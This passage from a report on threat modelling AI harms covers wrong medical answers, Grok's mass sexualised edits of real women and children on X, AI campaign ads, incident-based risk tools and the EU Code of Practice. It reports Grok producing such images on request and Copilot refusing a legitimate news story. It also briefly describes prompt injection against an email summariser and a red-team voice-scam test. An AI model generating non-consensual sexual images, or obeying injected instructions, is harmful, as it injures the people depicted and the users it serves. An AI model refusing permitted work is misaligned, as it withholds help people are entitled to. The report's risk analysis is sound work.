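The wrong answers covered here are unintentional. Deliberate deception using AI needs a separate scenario, as does a company's liability for what its chatbot tells customers.

### One dangerous answer or many slightly worse ones

If a model update raises the share of health summaries with a harmful claim from 13% to 14%, the number of people hurt rises from 130 to 140 on the assumptions above. Nobody could identify the ten people the update had hurt, and a severity scale for single incidents would not show the change.

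Suppose the update instead lowers the share to 12%, but also gives 1,000 people an answer with ten times the correct dose of a common heart medicine. Most of them are about to take the tablets, so they are far more likely to act on the answer than the average reader. If half believe it, half of those take the dose and a fifth of those fall seriously ill, this one error hurts 50 people. The total rises to 170 even though the average summary has improved.

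A provider can correct a dangerous answer once somebody finds it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. This doesn't correct errors in the millions of other answers, and it relies on an outsider to find the error. For severe errors, a provider can write a list of claims that must never appear, as the physicians did, and test every new model against it before release.

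Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to go further and switch off summaries for complex or risky questions. This would prevent some injuries, but a crude filter also blocks legitimate questions. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot refused to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, apparently because the topic had triggered a safety rule. A narrower filter that covers doses, drug interactions and emergency symptoms would block fewer legitimate questions.

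To detect a gradual decline, the provider can use tolerance-based monitoring and grade a random sample of real answers every month, with the same criteria and graders. Reliably detecting a rise from 13% to 14% would require grading roughly 20,000 answers before the update and as many after it, so the provider would probably need an AI grader, with physicians checking part of the sample.

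## False images of real people made with consumer tools

An image tool that undresses a stranger in a photograph has usually done what its user asked, unlike a chat assistant that gives a wrong medical answer. The largest known case began in late December 2025, when people on the social network X started telling Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in pictures.

### Eleven days on X

Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter images. On 29 December, X added a feature for editing real photographs, The Independent reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, describes the feature as a one-click tool.

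Demand rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The feature was new, so use would probably have grown anyway, but Musk's post showed a very large audience the kind of image Grok would make.

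*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January. On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X began allowing only paying users to create images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped all users from asking the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

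With these limits in place, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) still on Grok's website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented.

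### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives the estimate of about 3 million.

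The sample is large enough that the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the estimate more than chance does. An image counted if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. If a woman asked Grok to show her in a new swimsuit, that image would count. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the centre did not assess consent. Yet the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million "non-consensual".

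The Guardian reported on roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests to remove or add clothing in images of real women or minors without their consent. The sample is small and may not be typical.

Two other teams made their own counts. One was AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the other was the New York Times analysis by Conger and colleagues:

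| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

These results are closer than they first appear. In the AI Forensics count, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%. This agreement is useful because Musk and the Center for Countering Digital Hate are opponents in court, so a reader might otherwise suspect the centre of choosing a method that made X look bad.

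All three teams counted images. Nobody has published the number of people in them, and one woman may appear in dozens.

### Why it spread so far

Undressing software is much older than Grok's editing feature. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The Times estimates that Grok produced at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days, passing the total that the forum had built up over a much longer time. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts videos and the other counts still images, and the forum's material was probably more explicit than images of women in bikinis.

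The photographs were already on X, and many were selfies that women had posted themselves. A user could get Grok to alter one with a short reply, and Grok then published the altered copy where the woman and her followers could see it. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under hers. With a separate undressing app, a user has to find the app, upload a photograph and decide whether to show anyone the result.

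In the Trinity sample, users also coached one another in public replies on how to word requests, and suggested further changes to Grok's pictures. At the peak, people were using Grok to undress others in images thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows how the effects of these features multiply. If 1,000 people each make one image with a private app and one in 20 posts the result, the public sees 50 images. If the same tool on a social network attracts five times as many people and publishes everything they make, the public sees 5,000 images, although the image model is no better.

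Outsiders could count the images only because they were posted publicly. When X restricted Grok's account, the number of public images fell, but nobody outside the company can tell how many users moved to the app or the website.

### Whether xAI could have foreseen it

Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs that the regulator did not know what Grok had done with nudification until Ofcom investigated, saying "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom was looking from outside, whereas xAI could test the feature before releasing it and had good reasons to test for this misuse in particular.

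The forum's history was public, and incident databases already held many cases of fake pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that since March 2025 British law has required services like X to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. That duty began nine months before the feature appeared.

EU law requires a similar assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

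Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. The European Commission has not ruled on this. The legal boundary between the two products is irrelevant to a threat model, though, because the harm came from joining them.

The size of the surge was harder to predict because it depended on Musk's post and on imitation. A provider can prepare by releasing a feature to a small group first, capping the number of edits and monitoring what people ask for. At the centre's average of 190 sexualised images a minute, users would have made about 800,000 during the three-day delay between Ofcom's first contact and the restriction of access to paying users.

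### Investigations, lawsuits and a ban

Neither the British nor the EU investigation has reached a decision. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, to which X can respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has warned that British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom may therefore find it harder to act against Grok's own app than against Grok's account on X.

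The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was also undecided on 3 December. The day before, an EU ban on "nudification" tools had taken effect under the AI Act. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Providers must build in adequate safeguards such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

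A fake picture of an adult in a bikini may fall outside both quoted phrases, and such pictures probably made up a large part of what Grok produced. A team that tested only for nudity might therefore comply with the ban and still allow much of what happened in January.

Removal rules can also work too slowly, because a picture posted in reply to a woman's selfie can reach her friends within minutes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain and the United States now require platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

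xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", and police have arrested several. In July 2026 xAI sued a user while facing lawsuits of its own, Masnick and Bode reported. In one group of cases, people allege that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes the claims).

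Users are responsible for what they ask for, but Grok's account made and published the pictures, which is far more than an ordinary photo editor does. xAI could also stop millions of requests with one change, whereas the police have to pursue users one at a time. Clubic reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

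### AI-made campaign advertising

Political campaigns use image and video tools openly and with large budgets. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) gives that total for the US midterm elections in November and reports that it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mostly because the 2024 total was small, an implied $60,000 or so.

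Campaigns used AI in very different ways. Some used AI images in place of stock footage, which need not mislead anyone about a real person. At the other extreme, one deepfake showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% did not disclose this. That percentage does not measure deception, because a missing label matters far more on invented speech than on a generated image of scenery.

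None of these figures shows that an ad changed anyone's beliefs or vote. A researcher could test beliefs by showing one random group of voters the fabricated monologue, a second group an ordinary ad with the same claims, and a third group neither, then questioning all three groups a week later. The ordinary ad is needed because campaigns made misleading claims long before AI, and fabricated footage adds to the harm only if it persuades more people or is cheap enough that voters see more of it. Effects on votes would be harder to study, since people choose a candidate for many reasons.

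Attributing invented words to a real candidate can damage their reputation, which gives them a grievance even if the election result stays the same.

### One event under several headings

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women. That is about one in six of the women and one in a hundred of the men. "Associated with" is a broad category, and only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had a page that linked an undressing tool to their biography or portrait.

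Such an image violates a woman's privacy. It is also part of a pattern of discrimination, since the targets are overwhelmingly women, and it can be misinformation if viewers take it for real. A database that assigns only one label hides the other two harms and can point a planner towards an incomplete remedy:

| Only label | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy misses |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Restrict what the tool may do with people's photographs | The reason most targets are women |
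| Discrimination | Check whether the tool sexualises women more readily than men | A tool that abuses everyone equally would pass |
| Misinformation | Mark the image as AI-made | The woman is still humiliated |
| Malicious use | Ban the user | The tool still works for everyone else |

"Misinformation" describes the Grok images least well, because people who had seen the requests knew the images were fake. It describes the fabricated monologue much better. Since 2 December, providers of older generative AI systems in the EU have also had to mark their output in machine-readable form. These marks could help a voter judge a campaign video, but they would do very little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake image of her undressed.

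Databases can avoid the problem by allowing several labels. The written explanation in the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) already lists privacy, dignity and rights together. If researchers then use software to reduce each case to one risk type, as Allmendinger and colleagues did to compare incidents with company filings, the case is left out of the totals for the other types.

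### The misuse scenario

For deliberate misuse, the template's "cause" field needs three additions: who does it, why, and how easily.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Image editor built into a social network | Public product |
| Cause | Misuse, made easier by design choices | Public posts; dates of release and restriction |
| Actor | Ordinary users with no technical skill | Sampled posts |
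| Motive | Sexual interest, harassment, amusement or attention | Inferred from the posts |
| Ease | One short reply to a photograph | Public posts |
| Failure | The tool makes the image and publishes it | Three separate counts |
| Safeguards that should have stopped it | Refusing to undress real people; not publishing edits automatically; a limited first release | X restricted edits of real people after 16 days, and only on Grok's account |
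| Person harmed | Mostly women, and some children, who may never have used Grok | Image samples |
| Severity | Loss of privacy and public humiliation; sexual abuse in the case of children | Victims' statements; image samples |
| Likelihood | Roughly 40 to 65% of the images Grok posted at the peak | Three separate counts |

The likelihood entry is more reliable than those for face matching, hiring or health answers because the images were public. It is a share of the images made, so it does not give the chance that any particular woman will be targeted.

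Before release, a team can test the main safeguard using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. Testers should ask for swimsuits and underwear as well as nudity, reword each request that the tool refuses, and tell it outright that the person pictured objects. They should repeat every test in the app, on the website and in public replies, because X's January restrictions covered only Grok's public account.

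## Experiments on what past incidents teach developers

Anyone planning Grok's editing feature could have looked up earlier cases of fake pornography, but it is less clear that reading about past harms helps people foresee new ones. In a few small experiments, people listed more possible harms when they used a planning tool that included past incidents. None of these experiments tested the incidents on their own or checked whether the additional harms later occurred.

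### Incidents beside the prompt

An early test involved Farsight, a tool that Google researchers built for people who write prompts for AI products (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Farsight*, 2024). The tool compares a prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the closest headlines beside the prompt. It also uses a language model to generate possible uses of the product and a harm for each. The full version has a tree diagram for exploring uses, the people affected and the harms to them. Farsight Lite leaves out the tree.

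All 42 participants worked at Google. They first listed, without help, harms that an AI email summariser could cause. Next they considered software that flags abusive text. For this task, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite and 14 used a written guide based on existing harm checklists. Finally, all participants listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide listed 0.1 fewer. All three groups had the same practice, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains. Tiredness may explain part of the gap between the groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide wore some people out, and the study had no group working without an aid for comparison.

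Participants also changed how they searched for harms. At first, most started from a technical fault, such as a wrong summary. Later, more started from a particular user, such as a student who relies on summaries for coursework.

The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, but these ratings are unreliable. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

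The incidents may also have contributed little to the gains. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features, and some found the stories irrelevant. For example, the panel for a maths tutor showed general articles about chatbots that invent facts. Nobody saw the incidents without the AI-generated harms, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The study tested people only once, immediately after they used the tool, so it does not show whether the improvement lasted.

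### Language models that adapt old incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool meant to find more relevant incidents. The tool describes a new product and 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by features such as technology, industry and intended users, then ranks the incidents by shared features and similar wording. A language model uses the best matches to draft a scenario for the product.

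For a digital wallet called Fryda, a search by wording alone picked a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. RiskLens picked a case in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. The Character.AI case is much more useful to Fryda's developers because a wallet and a role-play chatbot, though very different products, both store private records in user accounts.

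GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the RiskLens choice better in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). That figure probably overstates the tool's performance, because GPT-4o had also scored the examples used to train the tool's ranking. The result therefore partly measures how well RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's scoring. One of the researchers checked 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time, which gives some support to its judgments but is not an independent test.

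Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment, use the tool and then revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. This is weak evidence because there was no control group, and most people would expect their second draft to be better than their first.

In their comments, participants said they wanted the tool to compare more details, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the researchers added these. Safeguards matter because an incident caused by a missing check may not be relevant to a product that has that check.

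Developers should also be careful about letting one language model grade another's scenarios. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a model wrote 8,356 scenarios about AI agents at work. Forty-five workers each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios about their own job, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. A model that rated the full set gave an average of 4.81. Part of the difference may come from which scenarios the workers rated, but the model's ratings were probably too high. Plausibility is also a low standard, because a plausible scenario can still be trivial.

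*LITMUS* (2026) instead starts from research literature to identify the risks of a particular product, and reports close agreement with cases in the AI Incident Database. This method works poorly for risks that few researchers have written about, much as an incident search does for harms that no journalist has covered.

### What developers leave out

Incidents are most useful to developers if they include harms that the developers would otherwise miss. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models. In July 2024, they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because developers had left the template blank.

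They used a language model to sort the risks that developers did name, then compared them with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 recorded incidents. Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxic output (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). Together, these made up about half of the incidents. The other categories differed more:

| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
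|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers pay too little attention to malicious use. The figures support this for developers, but the gap for researchers is modest.

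The developers' percentages partly reflect how often warnings were copied, because the comparison counted duplicate mentions. A warning pasted into hundreds of cards counted hundreds of times. The size of the gap also depends on which database is used, since the share of malicious use was about twice as high in the merged collection that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

Some of the omissions are excusable because the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what products others will build with it. The only warning in one model card was that the model "outputs realistic faces". A recorded incident can give a planner the missing details, such as the actor, method and victim. In one case, fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues recommend tools such as *RiskRAG* (2025), which drafts risk reports from both model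 cards and incidents.

### Failures that benchmarks leave untested

Developers often judge a model's safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, argue that benchmarks miss most of the ways AI harms children. They classified 1,331 incidents involving under-18s by the type of harm and the most direct failure behind it.

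The most common harms to individual children concerned dignity and identity (475 incidents), mainly sexualised images and sexual exploitation. Psychological harms came next (409), followed by loss of autonomy (135) and physical harm (85). The failures fell into four groups:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper use | 297 | 22% |
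| The model's own behaviour, such as unreliability or hallucination | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

A benchmark mainly tests the model's own behaviour. It can also test whether a model refuses some harmful requests, so it could cover part of the misuse group. Three of the incidents show what such tests would leave out:

| Incident | What a test of single answers misses | Safeguard |
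|---|---|---|
| Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates (2023) | The girls had not consented and never used the app | Verify the consent of the person pictured |
| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot (2024) | Harm can build up without any single reply breaking a rule | Assess whole conversations and direct users to crisis help |
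| A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed a pupil (2025) | The response to a false alarm | Have a person confirm the alarm before armed police respond |

Jiao and colleagues argue from the kinds of failure they found that a product can pass a benchmark and still hurt a child. They did not run any benchmarks or check whether the products in these incidents had passed one, but their argument is convincing. In 2023, for example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The same answers could have passed a test that did not state the user's age. Developers could write better benchmarks, with stated ages and long conversations, but they would still have to test separately what a school does after an alarm.

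The counts are less certain than the argument. Most of the incidents (1,143) came from the OECD's monitor, which often lists one event several times, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that some related events may still be counted separately. Coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure. They disagreed most over similar labels, such as breaking social norms and breaking rules. Those two labels belong to the same group, so the 59% figure is probably more reliable than the figures for individual labels.

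### Working backwards from the harm

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail, can cover the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team did this in more than 80 operations. For each failure, the team records the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact.

Suppose a scammer (the actor) uses prompt injection (the technique) against an assistant that summarises email (the system). The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from other text, and the impact is a malicious link in the summary, which could lead to stolen data.

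The actor can also be an ordinary person with no bad intent. In one operation, testers asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without stating their gender. They made 50 images for each prompt and counted how often the model showed men and women in each role. In another, they posed as users in distress. The team recorded that role-play under "defense evasion", although a distressed person is not trying to evade anything. The label reflects the scheme's origins in security.

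Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team starts there and works backwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this makes their findings more likely to relate to real-world risks. The same model can do much more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Testers can also skip attacks that need an ability the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow instructions hidden in it. This advice comes from experience, and the team did not compare its method with one that starts from known attacks.

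Working backwards also helps a planner learn more from a single incident. If a patient has taken ten times the correct dose, the pharmacy chain can list other routes to the same harm, whether or not they have happened before. The leaflet itself may be wrong, the patient may have typed the wrong tablet strength, or someone may have hidden an instruction in a document that the assistant reads.

### Whether examples narrow the imagination

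Reading about past incidents could also make a planner's list worse. Someone who has just read five stories about leaked chats may think of ten more ways to leak a chat and overlook fraud. Researchers who study brainstorming call this fixation.

The Farsight study offers some evidence against this worry. After using the tool, more participants considered knock-on harms and people who had never used the product. But these changes were weaker with Farsight Lite, which showed the same news stories without the tree diagram, so the tree is a more likely cause than the news stories. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such tools could lead people to overlook some types of harm.

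In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people to compare teams with and without an AI tool that suggested ideas and found related incidents. Some teams considered a companion chatbot, and others a system for allocating donated kidneys.

| | Risks listed with the tool | Risks listed without it | Average novelty with the tool (out of 3) | Average novelty without it |
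|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 96 | 80 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The differences in novelty were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the tool made individual ideas less original. However, an average novelty score would not show whether a team had listed several original risks of one type and missed every other type. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the AI's suggestions mostly concerned the model's abilities, while people thought more about long-term effects and wider systems. A team that relied heavily on the suggestions might end up with a narrower list.

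Participants liked seeing real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, because these made the risks more concrete. Some worried about the AI's influence, and one said that without it "maybe we would come with different ideas". Another admitted that the team became less critical of the tool when time was short.

People who see no incidents are still open to influence. OWASP, a nonprofit that promotes software security, uses experts' votes to compile a list of the ten main risks for products built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) warns that recent reading and the previous year's list can sway those votes. A deliberately varied set of incidents may be better than whatever the experts happen to remember.

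A direct test would have to measure the range of scenarios as well as their number. Suppose one pharmacy team reads three stories about wrong doses and writes 12 scenarios, ten of them about doses. Another team reads nothing and writes eight, covering doses, leaked prescriptions, fraud and unfair treatment. The first team's list is longer but probably makes a worse threat model, because it covers fewer types of harm. Researchers could randomly assign teams to read no incidents, incidents from their own industry or incidents from other industries, then count the types of harm each team finds. They could also compare the lists with incidents reported over the following year.

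For now, a team is safest writing its own scenarios before it opens a database. Several workshop participants preferred this order, and it takes almost no extra effort. The team can then search for incidents by type of failure as well as by industry, and use them to add what it missed. It also needs to consider what a new model can do that older ones could not. Microsoft's testers, for example, connected a persuasive language model to speech software to see whether it could carry out a scam by voice.

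## Rules and company frameworks that turn incidents into scenarios

Most teams can choose whether to look up past incidents before they plan, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have less choice in the EU, where the AI Act obliges them to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they have done so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

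### From an incident to a scenario

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through damage to health, safety, security, rights or society, and be able to spread at scale. In the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a signatory assesses these risks before releasing a model:

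1. It lists risks that could come from the model, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take account of serious incidents and near misses, and the code suggests incident databases as one source.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and keeps those that are systemic.
3. It adds four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever the first two steps produced.
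4. It writes scenarios for each risk.
5. It works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates probability and severity.
6. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead.

The four compulsory risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps people to carry out attacks or contributes to accidents.
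- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

After a model's release, a serious incident or near miss can also oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. This applies even if the incident involved another company's similar model. However, the code does not require companies to report near misses individually, so a signatory may not hear about, or learn from, a competitor's near miss.

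The code sets almost no requirements for what a scenario must contain. Signatories must write an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, and the glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk might materialise. The next step, risk modelling, must specify the pathways to harm. According to the glossary, many people call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

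The requirements for reporting a serious incident are far more detailed, and they match the scenario template closely:

| Template field | What a serious incident report must contain |
|---|---|
| System | The model, and any material that shows its involvement |
| Cause | The chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs |
| Failure | The outputs that led to the incident |
| Safeguard that should have stopped it | Any protection that failed or that someone got around |
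| Person harmed | The victim or affected group |
| Severity | The resulting harm |
| Likelihood | No estimate; only related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses |

A signatory could use the same headings for its scenarios, which would make them easier to check and to compare with what later happens. A short list of vague scenarios makes it easier for a company to conclude that a new model's scenarios are not materially different from an older model's. If the company concludes this, and two further conditions hold, the new model counts as "similarly safe" and the company is exempt from some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access.

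### Where bias, privacy and false information drop out

The code lists discrimination, privacy, false content and intimate images made without consent as examples for signatories to draw on in their first list. It also treats biased output and hallucination as possible sources of systemic risk. None of these is among the four compulsory risks. Manipulation, one of the four, comes closest to false information, but it covers strategic attempts to mislead, not errors such as an assistant misstating a dose.

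The main obstacle is the rule that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A harm can be common and severe and still fail this test if a much simpler system could cause it. Here is how the five kinds of harm described earlier would probably fare:

| Harm | Where it enters | Why it may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | It does not | The software is not a general-purpose model |
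| Biased screening of job applicants | Discrimination; biased output | Simple software can discriminate too |
| Exposed chat histories | Privacy | The fault is often in a web page or database |
| Wrong medical answers | Public health; false content; hallucination | Less advanced models also give them |
| Sexualised images of real people | Intimate images; child abuse material | Undressing apps existed before the newest models |

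A signatory could reasonably keep some of these. The code lists wide reach as a characteristic that contributes to systemic risk, and when in doubt, signatories are supposed to consider how probable and severe the harm is. On that reading, the assessment should cover a model that gives medical advice to hundreds of millions of people. But the company largely decides what to include, and it can also apply looser standards to risks outside the four compulsory ones. It must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do for the compulsory risks, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

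Other laws cover part of what drops out, including the AI Act's delayed rules on high-risk hiring and biometric tools.

### What companies track

CSET, the Georgetown centre behind one of the incident taxonomies, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. Companies had written their own frameworks before the chapter existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

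OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers a narrow range of harms. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability in detail: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI moved to its other policies. The EU code is broader in this respect because its signatories must still assess manipulation.

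Incidents that fall far below the threshold for halting a release can still deserve study. For example, an agent that breaks into one small website may reveal a weakness that matters much more in a stronger model. A high threshold makes sense for release decisions, because a company that stopped for every wrong answer would never release a model.

The AI Office has encouraged companies to learn more from ordinary use. At a July 2026 meeting, it told signatories that data on how people use a released model, and on how the model behaves, can contribute to systemic risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further because a competitor may be deploying an unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses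 only in exceptional circumstances.

### Designing a reporting system

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which between 70% and 91%, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats would effectively reduce that risk. In the same survey, 98% thought such disclosure was technically feasible.

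They can still disagree about what such a system is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, studies nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices a designer must make. The table applies them to the EU code, the plan Australia announced in November 2026, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim call the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

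| Choice | US aviation system | EU code | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability, with some learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation staff, to NASA | Model providers, to the AI Office and national authorities | AI developers, to the government |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, rights and security | Hacks and other serious incidents |
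| How far the event must have gone | Near misses count | Serious incidents; near misses only as patterns | Not settled |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary code for meeting a legal duty | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Protected | Known to the authorities | Not settled |
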